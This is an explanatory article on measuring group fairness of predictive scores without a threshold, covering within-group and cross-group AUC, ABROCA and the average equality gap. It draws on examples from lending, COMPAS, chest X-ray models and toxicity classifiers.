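# Measuring group fairness on predicted scores without a threshold: AUC-based and distributional measures

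## Scores, thresholds and the groups being compared

Many predictive models give each person or item a score rather than a decision. A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay, a recidivism score estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again, and a toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a comment abusive. Group fairness concerns whether such models treat groups of people, such as men and women, alike. To apply most measures of group fairness, an analyst first picks a threshold, a cut-off that turns each score into a decision, and then counts how often members of each group score above it or how often the decision is wrong.

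*fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025), a paper on the software package of the same name, describes a typical case in which a model predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 28 days. At the threshold the authors set, 0.41, the model misses 38 percent of the deaths among women and 62 percent of the deaths among men. Both figures, and the gap between them, could be quite different at 0.3 or 0.6. A hospital that used the predictions only to order a waiting list would have no threshold at which to calculate them.

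Other measures use the score itself, over its whole range. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, prefer the term "disparity" measures, because a large gap between groups may have an explanation or justification that cannot be seen from the scores alone.

### Why a score may have no single threshold

Lenders change their score thresholds as their appetite for risk changes. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, describe a bank that must choose its scoring model before it knows the threshold, because its risk aversion will vary while the model is in use. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that more American banks raised their minimum credit scores for credit cards than lowered them in the third quarter of 2024. The Federal Reserve's *The July 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion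 Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026) found most loan terms unchanged. It asked banks about their minimum score and also about how far they lend to people who fall short of it, so a bank's official cut-off may not be the one it applies.

The American mortgage market applies several thresholds to the same kind of score. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, announced in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) that it would drop the minimum score of 620 for new cases in its automated system from 16 November 2025 and rely on a broader assessment of credit risk. Its *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) still sets minimum scores for loans that a human underwriter assesses. Individual lenders also set their own minimums. Forward Lending's *Fannie Mae HomeReady Conforming Product Matrix* (2026) requires a score of at least 550 for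 one Fannie Mae programme, or 600 when the loan exceeds 80 percent of the home's value. An audit of the score at 620 would have covered only one of these thresholds, which Fannie Mae has since dropped for new automated cases.

The organization that builds a score is often not the one that uses it to make decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score already counts as an automated decision under European data protection law when the lender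 "draws strongly" on it, so the company that produces the score has a legal duty even though it does not set the threshold.

SCHUFA's customers also vary. Its new score will replace six industry scores, for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25 percent of the companies that used the old scores have adopted the new one, and about half are expected to have done so by the end of 2026. A bank and a mail-order shop have little reason to use the same threshold. Becker and colleagues, who work at SCHUFA, add the example of COMPAS, a recidivism score that one organisation developed to support the decisions of others. They argue that when nobody knows the final decision or the consequences of a wrong one, an analyst can assess fairness fully only by summarising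 the disparities across the entire score.

Some scores set a price directly instead of feeding into a yes-or-no decision. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) sets a one-off charge to the lender based on the borrower's score. For a long-term purchase loan worth between 75 and 80 percent of the home's value, the charge is 0.375 percent of the loan at a score of 780 or more and 2.75 percent at 639 or less. On a $300,000 loan, those charges are $1,125 and $8,250. The table has nine score bands, and the charge rises with each lower band even when the loan is approved. If one group's scores run lower, the gap affects its members who get loans as well as those who do not. *FairPOT* (2025) gives a similar example from medicine, where a patient with a score of 0.7 may receive care before a patient with 0.6 even though both are above the hospital's threshold.

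### The four sets and a running example

The two groups are called A and B. Each person has a true label, which is 1 if the favourable outcome occurs (the borrower repays) and 0 if it does not. People with label 1 are called positives and those with label 0 negatives. A higher score is always better for the person. Group and label together split the population into four sets: A's positives (A⁺), A's negatives (A⁻), B's positives (B⁺) and B's negatives (B⁻).

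A small example on a scale from 0 to 100 gives each set four people.

| Set | Scores |
|---|---|
| A⁺ | 60, 70, 80, 90 |
| A⁻ | 30, 40, 50, 66 |
| B⁺ | 35, 45, 55, 65 |
| B⁻ | 5, 15, 25, 41 |

Each score in B is 25 points lower than the corresponding score in A. Half of each group repays, and the model makes the same ranking error in both groups, scoring one negative above one positive (66 above 60 in A, 41 above 35 in B).

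The basic tool for describing such a set is its distribution function, or CDF. For any value t, the CDF F(t) is the share of the set whose score is at most t. Three of B's four positives score 57 or less, so F(57; B⁺) = 0.75. The true positive rate at a threshold t is the share of positives who score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives who do. Both follow at once from the CDFs:

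TPR of A at t = 1 − F(t; A⁺)

FPR of A at t = 1 − F(t; A⁻)

Subtracting B's true positive rate from A's leaves F(t; B⁺) − F(t; A⁺). The gap in true positive rates at a threshold is therefore the vertical distance between two CDFs at that point, and the same holds for false positive rates with the two sets of negatives. Choosing a threshold means choosing where along the scale to measure that distance. In the example the choice matters a good deal:

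| Threshold | TPR of A | TPR of B | TPR gap | FPR of A | FPR of B | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 38 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 57 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 57, every creditworthy member of A gets a loan but only one in four of B's does, a gap of 0.75. At 50 the gap is 0.5. At 95 it is zero because the lender rejects everyone. It is also zero at 28, where every creditworthy member is accepted, but there the lender also accepts all of A's uncreditworthy members and only one of B's four. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, accounts for this second disparity by measuring the gap among positives and the gap among negatives and taking the larger. That larger gap still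 varies between 0 and 0.75 as the threshold moves, even though the scores don't change.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, from the top of the scale to the bottom. For group A, the curve starts at the bottom-left corner, where nobody passes. As the threshold drops below 90, 80 and 70, three positives pass and the curve climbs straight up to 0.75. The negative at 66 moves it a quarter of the way to the right. The positive at 60 lifts it to 1, and the remaining negatives move it along the top to the right-hand corner. The curve would reach the top before moving right if the score put every positive above every negative, and it would follow the diagonal, apart from chance variation, if the score ordered people at random.

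The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. For A, the area consists of a strip 0.25 wide and 0.75 high and a strip 0.75 wide and 1 high, so the AUC is 0.1875 + 0.75 = 0.9375.

AUC has a second meaning, and the fairness measures rely on it. Each quarter of the horizontal axis belongs to one of A's four negatives, and the height of the curve over that quarter is the share of positives who outscore that person. The negative at 66 has three of the four positives above it, and each of the other negatives has all four. Averaging those heights gives the area, and it also gives the chance that a randomly drawn positive outscores a randomly drawn negative. Counting pairs confirms it: A has 16 pairs of one positive and one negative, the positive has the higher score in 15, and 15/16 is 0.9375. With ties counting half, the general definition is

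AUC = Pr(positive's score > negative's score) + ½ Pr(the two scores are equal).

An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means no better than chance. AUC depends only on comparisons between scores, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. The two sets being compared can come from different groups and can even have the same label. For example, AUC can measure the chance that a member of A⁺ outscores a member of B⁻, or of B⁺. For A⁺ and B⁺, the ideal value is 0.5, because neither group's positives should tend to outscore the other's.

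### Independence, separation and calibration

Smith and colleagues sort the common group fairness criteria into independence, separation and sufficiency, and state them for decisions made at a single threshold. Each criterion also has a version for the score itself. For sufficiency, most work on scores uses the closely related idea of calibration.

Independence, also called strong demographic parity, holds when scores have the same distribution in each group, so that F(t; A) = F(t; B) for every t. The same share of A and of B then passes at any common threshold a lender picks. The running example violates independence because a threshold of 50 passes five of A's eight members and two of B's. Independence does not depend on labels, which is its main weakness as an ideal. Becker and colleagues point out that when the groups differ in their share of positives, even a score that predicted every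 outcome perfectly would violate it.

Separation requires the same equality among people with the same true label: F(t; A⁺) = F(t; B⁺) and F(t; A⁻) = F(t; B⁻) for every t. True positive rates and false positive rates are then equal between the groups at every threshold. Researchers call this property equalized odds when they consider only one threshold. The groups' overall scores can still differ, but only if their shares of positives differ. Separation also implies a weaker condition, that the average score of positives is the same in both groups, and likewise for negatives. In the example, A's positives average 75 and B's average 50, so this condition fails and separation does too. Equal averages would not have established separation, because two distributions can have the same average and still differ.

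A score is calibrated within groups if, among the members of each group who score s, a share s turn out positive. On the 0 to 100 scale, 60 percent of the people who score 60 should repay, in both A and B. Sufficiency requires only that a score of 60 go with the same repayment rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. If sufficiency fails, a lender who sees both the score and the group has a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the group, as Becker and colleagues observe. Because few people share an exact score, analysts usually sort scores into bins and compare the average prediction with the actual outcome in each. *KAISEN* does this for every group with two ways of drawing the bins, since the choice of bins can bias the result. In the running example, half of each group repays, so a calibrated score would average 50 in both. The scores average 60.75 in A and 35.75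 in B, so they are not calibrated in either group. Calibration is a different requirement from separation, and when the groups differ in their share of positives, no score can meet both except in special cases.

### Two families of measures

Threshold-free measures differ mainly in which of the four sets they compare and in whether they use the order of the scores or their values.

| Measure | What it measures | Sets it compares |
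|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC gap | Difference between the two groups' AUCs | A⁺ with A⁻, and B⁺ with B⁻ |
| ABROCA | Area between the two groups' ROC curves | A⁺ with A⁻, and B⁺ with B⁻ |
| Cross-group AUC (xAUC) | Chance that a positive of one group outscores a negative of the other | A⁺ with B⁻, and B⁺ with A⁻ |
| Average equality gap (AEG) | How far the chance that a member of one group outscores a member of the other with the same label departs from one half | A⁺ with B⁺, or A⁻ with B⁻ |
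| Wasserstein-1 distance | Least average change in score that turns one group's distribution into the other's | A with B, A⁺ with B⁺, or A⁻ with B⁻ |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Largest vertical gap between two CDFs | A with B, A⁺ with B⁺, or A⁻ with B⁻ |
| Total variation distance | Largest difference between the groups' shares in any one set of scores | A with B, A⁺ with B⁺, or A⁻ with B⁻ |
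| Rank-based Wasserstein distance | Wasserstein-1 distance after each score gives way to its rank in the whole population | A with B, A⁺ with B⁺, or A⁻ with B⁻, with ranks from all four sets |

The measures in the first four rows form a family derived from the ROC curve. They test whether the score orders people equally well. Vogel and colleagues show that the AUC-based fairness conditions in the literature share one form, in which one AUC is set equal to another and each AUC compares two of the four sets or mixtures of them. The measures in the remaining rows form the distributional family and test whether the groups receive the same scores. Comparing A as a whole with B tests independence, and comparing people with the same label tests separation.

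The example shows that the two questions can have different answers. Moving B down by 25 points changes nobody's place within B, so the score ranks people as well within B as within A. Yet every member of B scores 25 points below a counterpart in A, and a lender who prices by the score will charge the member of B more. The shift also makes the ranking worse when the groups compete for the same loans, because B's best borrower, who scores 65 and repays, ranks below a member of A who scores 66 and defaults.

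## Comparing ranking accuracy within each group

The simplest way to compare how well a score ranks two groups is to calculate an AUC for each group from its own members and subtract one from the other:

Within-group AUC gap = AUC of A − AUC of B

Many authors report the absolute difference between the two groups' AUCs, which does not show which group the model ranks less accurately. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal imaging models, does this and reports the difference only when both AUCs exist, since a group without positives or without negatives has no pairs to compare.

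In the running example, the score orders 15 of 16 pairs correctly in both A and B, so the gap in ranking accuracy is zero, even though each score in B is 25 points lower than the corresponding score in A.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, a common way to summarize the differences in AUC is the gap between the largest and the smallest. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use this gap to audit models that read skin images and chest X-rays. PanDerm, a model built for dermatology, distinguishes malignant from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.858 for the lightest skin types, 0.759 for the intermediate ones and 0.811 for the darkest, so the gap is 0.099.

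The gap alone does not show how good the ranking is. A model that ordered everyone at random would have a gap of zero, and Franco and colleagues warn that a gap can shrink because the best-served group gets worse. Some audits therefore also report the AUC of the worst-served group, which is 0.759 for PanDerm. For the baseline model in *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), the median worst-group AUC and median gap over 15 chest findings are 0.760 and 0.031 by sex, and 0.731 and 0.052 by age. The paper also lists the standard deviation of the groups' AUCs, which is redundant when there are only two groups because it is half the gap.

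Another option is to compare each group with the population as a whole. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, report each group's AUC as a difference from the overall AUC. They first resample the test images so that the demographic groups are equally large and the disease is as common as before. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe a similar rule for recommendation systems at LinkedIn, where the groups consist of the people who view the recommendations. The rule flags a group when

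overall AUC − AUC of the group > τ

where τ is a tolerance that the company sets in advance. A group that does better than the population raises no flag. LinkedIn has designed this check but not yet deployed it. In production it applies the same rule to NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to the top of a list, and it does so with encrypted estimates of members' race.

The overall AUC is an awkward benchmark for each group's AUC because it also counts pairs whose members come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write it as a weighted average of the AUCs within groups and the AUCs between them. In the running example, the score correctly orders 30 of the 32 within-group pairs but only 25 of the 32 mixed pairs, so the overall AUC is 55/64, or 0.859. Each group's AUC is 0.078 higher than that, so a rule like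 LinkedIn's would flag neither group at any tolerance. The score's errors on mixed pairs lower the overall AUC and therefore the standard that each group has to meet.

### Why the gap ignores a shift

The zero in the running example follows from a general property of AUC. Take any strictly increasing function g, replace every score s in group B with g(s), and leave group A alone. For a positive in B with score s and a negative in B with score r,

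s > r exactly when g(s) > g(r), and s = r exactly when g(s) = g(r).

Every pair in B therefore keeps its result, so B's AUC does not change. A's AUC does not change either, because A's scores have not changed, so the gap between the two AUCs is the same as before.

Applying a strictly increasing function to B's scores, such as subtracting 25 or 1,000 points, does not change B's AUC. If 1,000 points were subtracted, every member of B would rank below every member of A, and a lender who kept to the original scale would accept no one in B, yet the within-group AUC gap would still be zero. Rounding B's scores to the nearest ten could change B's AUC because rounding is not strictly increasing and can create ties.

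A gap of zero therefore does not establish that separation holds. Separation does require the two AUCs to be equal, though, so a true gap other than zero proves that it fails.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found what looks like a shift of this kind in chest X-rays. They tested 117 models, each of which detects one finding, such as pneumonia, and applies a single threshold to all patients. At the two American hospitals in their data that record race, no model had a statistically significant race gap in AUC. But the false alarm rate, the share of X-rays without the finding that the model flagged anyway, differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

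If one group's scores were simply shifted lower, the model would raise fewer false alarms in that group and also miss more disease. At the first hospital, the same race group had the fewest false alarms and the lowest detection rate in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance. The evidence for a pure shift is incomplete, because the differences in detection rates were not themselves significant and the AUCs may have differed. The median AUC gap at that hospital was 0.060, and a gap typically had to be about 0.082 to be statistically significant.

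### ABROCA and curves that cross

Two groups can have the same AUC but ROC curves of different shapes. Suppose groups A and B each have eight borrowers. From highest score to lowest, A has three who repay, four who default and one who repays, while B has two who repay, two who default, two who repay and two who default. In each group, the repayer scores higher than the defaulter in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so both AUCs are 0.75. But a lender who will accept no defaulters can accept three of A's four repayers and only two of B's. A lender who will accept up to half of each group's defaulters can accept all four of B's repayers but still only three of A's.

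Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure in which such differences do not cancel. They called it the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(u) − ROC_B(u)| du

Here ROC_A(u) is A's true positive rate at the point where its false positive rate is u. In the example, A's curve is 0.25 higher over the left half of the plot and B's is 0.25 higher over the right half, so ABROCA is 0.25 and the AUC gap is zero.

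The AUC gap is the same integral without the absolute value signs. Because positive and negative stretches can only cancel when the signs are left in,

|AUC of A − AUC of B| ≤ ABROCA.

ABROCA equals the absolute difference in AUC when one group's ROC curve never falls below the other's. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with AUCs of 0.8 and 0.6 whose true curves do not cross, and ABROCA settled at 0.2 as the samples grew. Chance inflates ABROCA in small samples, and *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) offers a significance test to address this.

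ABROCA compares the groups at equal false positive rates, which two groups usually reach at different thresholds. Gardner and colleagues describe it as a comparison across all possible thresholds, which is easy to misread as comparing the groups at the same threshold. In the running example, the two curves coincide, so ABROCA is zero. Both curves pass through the point with a false positive rate of 0.25 and a true positive rate of 0.75, but A reaches it at a threshold of 62 and B at 37. A lender who applied a threshold of 62 to everyone would accept three of A's four good borrowers and one of B's.

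Where two groups' curves meet, the model satisfies equalized odds with a single threshold only if both groups reach that point at the same threshold. Gardner and colleagues overlook this condition, through the same confusion, when they treat the meeting points as thresholds that satisfy equalized odds. In the running example, the curves meet everywhere, but the only shared thresholds that equalize both error rates are those that pass everybody or nobody.

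Gardner and colleagues applied ABROCA to five models that predict which students will drop out of an online course. They compared men with women, whose gender they inferred from first names, across 44 courses. Average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. The lowest value belonged to a naive Bayes model with an average AUC of 0.558, which is not much better than guessing. A model that guesses puts both groups' curves near the diagonal, so a model can have a low ABROCA simply because it predicts poorly for both groups. A classification tree, by contrast, had the best average AUC of the five, 0.715, and an ABROCA of 0.028, about a fifth lower than that of the logistic regression. Gardner and colleagues took this as evidence that accuracy and fairness, which they define as equal performance, need not conflict.

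ABROCA has remained popular in education research. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly, calculates it for each group against the largest group. The audit also reports each group's AUC and, at a threshold of 0.5, the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Only this last measure could reveal a shift in one group's scores relative to another's.

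### What the gap does detect

A within-group AUC gap appears when a model distinguishes positives from negatives less well in one group than in another. Suppose the model had less information about B and gave its lowest-scoring good borrower 20 points instead of 35. That borrower would rank below two of B's defaulters rather than one. B's AUC would fall to 14/16, or 0.875, and the gap would be 0.0625. Raising or stretching B's scores could not fix this, because it would not change their order. A lender would need better information about B, or a better model.

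Lotfinia and colleagues tested this sensitivity. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that the groups differed only by chance, and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. The median AUC gap was 0.042 when the noise had half the standard deviation of the scores, and 0.078 when it had the full standard deviation. At the higher noise level, the AUC gap revealed this kind of fault more often than the error rates at a fixed threshold did. Their test found a significant AUC gap in 64 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for detection rates and 33 percent for false alarm rates.

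Some of the largest gaps in recent medical audits are between age groups. Franco and colleagues trained four classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs. One had an overall AUC of 0.783, but its AUC was 0.840 for patients aged 41 to 60, 0.791 for older patients and 0.531, barely better than chance, for those aged 40 or under. The size of the gap is uncertain because the youngest group was also the smallest and the researchers calculated no confidence intervals. But the other three classifiers were also weakest in that group, with AUCs between 0.524 and 0.648. EVA-X, a larger model made for chest X-rays, had a gap of only 0.038 on the same task. Lotfinia and colleagues also found significant age gaps in AUC within hospitals, in 64 of their 117 models.

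A model with a higher overall AUC does not necessarily have smaller gaps between groups. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of adapting one chest X-ray model to eight diagnostic tasks. The most elaborate method had the highest overall AUC on every task, but it narrowed the differences between groups on some tasks and widened them on others.

We cannot tell what caused an AUC gap from the gap alone. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The race groups came from these hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could appear as a difference between races. An AUC gap can also arise because one group's true risks are more spread out, which makes its members easier to rank.

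### The accuracy equity argument

The within-group AUC became part of a public dispute over COMPAS, a recidivism score. The news organization ProPublica alleged that the score was biased because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants when scores were divided into "low risk" and everything else. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was fair by several other standards. One was "accuracy equity", its term for having about the same AUC within each racial group. By this standard, a score is fair if it is equally good in both groups at distinguishing people who will reoffend from people who will not.

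Both sides could be right about the numbers. In the running example, groups A and B have identical AUCs, but their true positive rates differ by 0.75 at a threshold of 57. Accuracy equity rules out one real injustice, a score that is informative about one group and close to noise for the other. It would be enough if courts compared Black defendants only with each other and white defendants only with each other, but courts use a single risk scale to rank all defendants together.

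Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk model on the COMPAS data, with higher scores meaning safer defendants. Its AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so by the standard of accuracy equity it was slightly more accurate for Black defendants. Across the two groups, a Black defendant who did not reoffend had a 0.604 probability of outscoring a white defendant who committed a new violent offence, while a white defendant who did not reoffend had a 0.813 probability of outscoring a Black defendant who did.

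## Comparing ranking accuracy across groups

The last two of these probabilities each compare a person from one group with a person from the other. Kallus and Zhou call such a probability a cross-group AUC, or xAUC. With ties counting half,

xAUC(A, B) = Pr(a positive of A outscores a negative of B)

and xAUC(B, A) is the chance that a positive of B outscores a negative of A. The gap between them is the xAUC disparity:

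xAUC disparity = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A)

In the running example, each of A's positives outscores each of B's negatives, so xAUC(A, B) is 16/16, or 1. B's positives outscore A's negatives in 9 of 16 pairs, so xAUC(B, A) is 0.5625. B's borrower with a score of 35 outscores one of A's defaulters, the borrower at 45 outscores two, and the borrowers at 55 and 65 outscore three each. The disparity is 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375, even though the two groups have identical within-group AUCs.

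An xAUC is an average, and the ranking errors it summarizes can be spread very unevenly across individuals. A's defaulter with a score of 30 ranks below all four of B's good borrowers, while A's defaulter with a score of 66 ranks above all of them. Kallus and Zhou recommend plotting these individual figures as well as their average. In their COMPAS data, they found 15 white defendants who reoffended but ranked as safer than nearly all the Black defendants who did not.

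Unlike the within-group gap, the disparity changes when all of one group's scores shift by the same amount. Adding 25 points to every score in B would make both cross-group AUCs 15/16 and the disparity zero. (Kallus and Zhou use transformations of this kind to adjust scores.) The measure therefore assumes that everyone's scores are compared on one scale. Kallus and Zhou point out that this is usually true where the law forbids treating groups differently, because a lender or court then has to apply the same threshold to everyone.

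If a score ranks every positive above every negative in the whole population, both cross-group AUCs are 1 and the disparity is zero, even when the groups differ in their share of positives.

### The four parts of the overall AUC

Written out in full, the overall AUC has two within-group terms and two cross-group terms. The weight of each AUC is the share of all pairs that it covers:

overall AUC = p_A n_A AUC(A) + p_B n_B AUC(B) + p_A n_B xAUC(A, B) + p_B n_A xAUC(B, A)

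Here p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all positives, and n_A and n_B are their shares of all negatives. In the running example all four shares are one half, so each AUC has a weight of 25 percent and the overall AUC is 0.859.

Because of these weights, a high overall AUC is weak evidence about how a small group fares. Suppose B supplied only a tenth of the positives and a tenth of the negatives, with the same scores as before. Pairs of a good borrower from B and a defaulter from A would then make up 9 percent of all pairs instead of 25 percent. The overall AUC would rise to 0.909, although B's good borrowers would still score below A's defaulters just as often.

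Kallus and Zhou also define balanced versions, which compare one group's members with everyone who has the opposite label:

xAUC¹(A) = Pr(a positive of A outscores a negative of either group)

xAUC⁰(A) = Pr(a positive of either group outscores a negative of A)

In the example, good borrowers from A outscore defaulters from either group in 31/32 of the possible pairs, and good borrowers from B do so in 24/32, a gap of 0.219. Comparing the two groups' xAUC¹ shows whether their positives are ranked differently against the same negatives, and comparing their xAUC⁰ shows whether their negatives are ranked differently against the same positives.

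### Why the two COMPAS readings point in opposite directions

Kallus and Zhou's 2019 analysis covered 6,167 people. They fitted a logistic regression to data such as age and prior arrests, and they averaged the results over 50 random divisions of the data, each with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. Arranging their four AUCs by the group of each person gives this table:

| | Black defendant who reoffended | White defendant who reoffended |
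|---|---|---|
| Black defendant who did not reoffend | 0.737 | 0.604 |
| White defendant who did not reoffend | 0.813 | 0.701 |

Each cell gives the chance that the person in the row ranks as safer than the person in the column. The accuracy equity argument uses only the 0.737 and the 0.701. Reading down either column gives the opposite impression, because in both, a white defendant who did not reoffend is more likely than a Black defendant who did not reoffend to rank as safer than the person in the column.

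To see how both can be true, suppose that the scores in each of the four sets follow a normal distribution. The cross-group AUC then has a closed form:

xAUC(A, B) = Φ( (μ_A1 − μ_B0) / √(σ²_A1 + σ²_B0) )

where μ_A1 and σ²_A1 are the mean and variance of A's positives, μ_B0 and σ²_B0 are those of B's negatives, and Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. If all the variances are equal, A has the higher within-group AUC when

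μ_A1 − μ_A0 > μ_B1 − μ_B0,

but A has the higher cross-group AUC when

μ_A1 + μ_A0 > μ_B1 + μ_B0.

The within-group comparison depends on how far apart a group's positives and negatives are, while the cross-group comparison depends on how high the group's scores are as a whole, so the two can vary independently. Suppose that A's good borrowers (positives) average 70 and its defaulters (negatives) 55, that B's average 60 and 40, and that every standard deviation is 10. B's AUC is 0.921 and A's is 0.856, so the score ranks B's members more accurately among themselves. But a good borrower from A outscores a defaulter from B with probability 0.983, while a good borrower from B outscores a defaulter from A with probability only 0.638.

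In this equal-variance case, if both gaps are zero, the groups' positives have the same mean and so do their negatives, so separation holds. With unequal variances, zero gaps no longer guarantee separation, and Kallus and Zhou show that a difference in spread can create an xAUC disparity even when the sums of the means are equal.

The COMPAS disparity of 0.209 is about seven times its standard error, given standard errors of 0.023 and 0.018 for the two cross-group AUCs. The within-group gap of 0.036 is less than twice its standard error. A more complicated ranking algorithm gave nearly the same cross-group AUCs, 0.599 and 0.827, so it is unlikely that the logistic regression caused the disparity.

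Kallus and Zhou also used the balanced versions to ask who benefits from the errors. Compared with all defendants who reoffended, Black defendants who did not reoffend had an xAUC¹ of 0.698 and white defendants who did not reoffend had 0.781, a gap of 0.083. The gap in xAUC⁰ was larger, at 0.125. Black reoffenders were ranked as riskier than people who did not reoffend with probability 0.766, and white reoffenders with probability 0.641. Kallus and Zhou concluded that the main problem was excessive benefit of the doubt for white defendants who went on to reoffend. That conclusion rests on a thin margin, because the two balanced gaps differ by only 0.042, and most of this difference comes from the uncertain within-group gap of 0.036.

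They repeated the analysis on three other public data sets:

| Data set and positive label | Groups | Within-group AUC | Cross-group AUC of each group's positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, heart disease within 10 years | Women / men | 0.768 / 0.768 | 0.737 / 0.795 |
| German credit, loan repaid | Under 25 / 25 and over | 0.726 / 0.788 | 0.708 / 0.802 |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | Black / white | 0.923 / 0.898 | 0.865 / 0.944 |

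In the Framingham data, a high score could bring preventive care, so it counts as favourable. Men and women have the same within-group AUC to three decimal places, but the model is less likely to rank a woman who will develop heart disease above a healthy man than to rank a man who will develop it above a healthy woman. In the Adult data, as in COMPAS, the group with the better within-group AUC has the worse cross-group AUC. In the German data, both comparisons favour older borrowers, but the data set has only 1,000 people and the standard errors are as high as 0.049.

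### Measures for toxicity classifiers

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for moderating online comments, independently arrived at the same cross-group comparisons. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* proposes five measures for classifiers that score how toxic a comment is. Each group consists of comments that mention an identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim", whoever wrote them. The paper compares each group with the rest of the data, called the background.

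Their labels reverse the convention used so far, since toxic comments are the positive class and a high score is bad for the comment's author. An AUC is the same in either direction, because a toxic comment scores higher on toxicity than a harmless one exactly when the harmless one scores higher on harmlessness. The names of the measures are harder to translate, so the table uses "toxic" and "harmless" throughout.

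| Measure | Comments it compares | What a poor value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments that mention the group | The model ranks comments about the group badly |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and harmless comments that mention the group | Harmless comments about the group get high toxicity scores |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and toxic comments that mention the group | Toxic comments about the group get low toxicity scores |
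| Positive average equality gap | Toxic comments that mention the group and toxic background comments | Scores for toxic comments are shifted |
| Negative average equality gap | Harmless comments that mention the group and harmless background comments | Scores for harmless comments are shifted |

Subgroup AUC is the within-group AUC, and BPSN and BNSP are the two cross-group AUCs. When "harmless" is the favourable label, BPSN is the xAUC of the group's positives against the background's negatives, and BNSP is the xAUC of the background's positives against the group's negatives. A low BPSN indicates a risk of false alarms about the group, and a low BNSP indicates a risk of missed abuse.

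The average equality gap, or AEG, is a different kind of comparison because both comments have the same label. For two groups A and B, the AEG among positives is

AEG = Pr(a positive of A outscores a positive of B) − ½

with ties counting half. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the ideal value is zero. In the running example, A's positives outscore B's in 15 of 16 pairs, so the AEG is 0.9375 − 0.5 = 0.4375. (That it equals the xAUC disparity is a coincidence.) Among negatives, A wins 14 of 16 pairs and the AEG is 0.375.

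The AEG is also an average of gaps in true positive rates. If we set the threshold at the score of each of B's positives in turn, counting that person as half above it, A's true positive rate averages 0.9375 and B's averages 0.5, a gap of 0.4375 again. Borkan and colleagues define the AEG both ways and call the definitions equivalent, but their printed formulas have opposite signs. Their results use the version in which a positive AEG means that comments about the group get higher toxicity scores than background comments.

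They also write that an AEG of zero means the two distributions have the same mean, which is wrong. It means that a randomly chosen member of one group is as likely to score above a randomly chosen member of the other as below. Suppose four positives in A all score 50 and those in B score 40, 40, 60 and 100. A's score is higher in half of the pairs and B's in the other half, so the AEG is zero, but the means are 50 and 60. If B's scores were 45, 45, 45 and 65 instead, both means would be 50, but A's score would be higher in three quarters of the pairs and the AEG would be 0.25.

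### What each measure detects

Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias to see which measures would respond:

| Simulated case | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | AEG, toxic | AEG, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift towards toxic | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Large shift towards toxic | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Large shift towards harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
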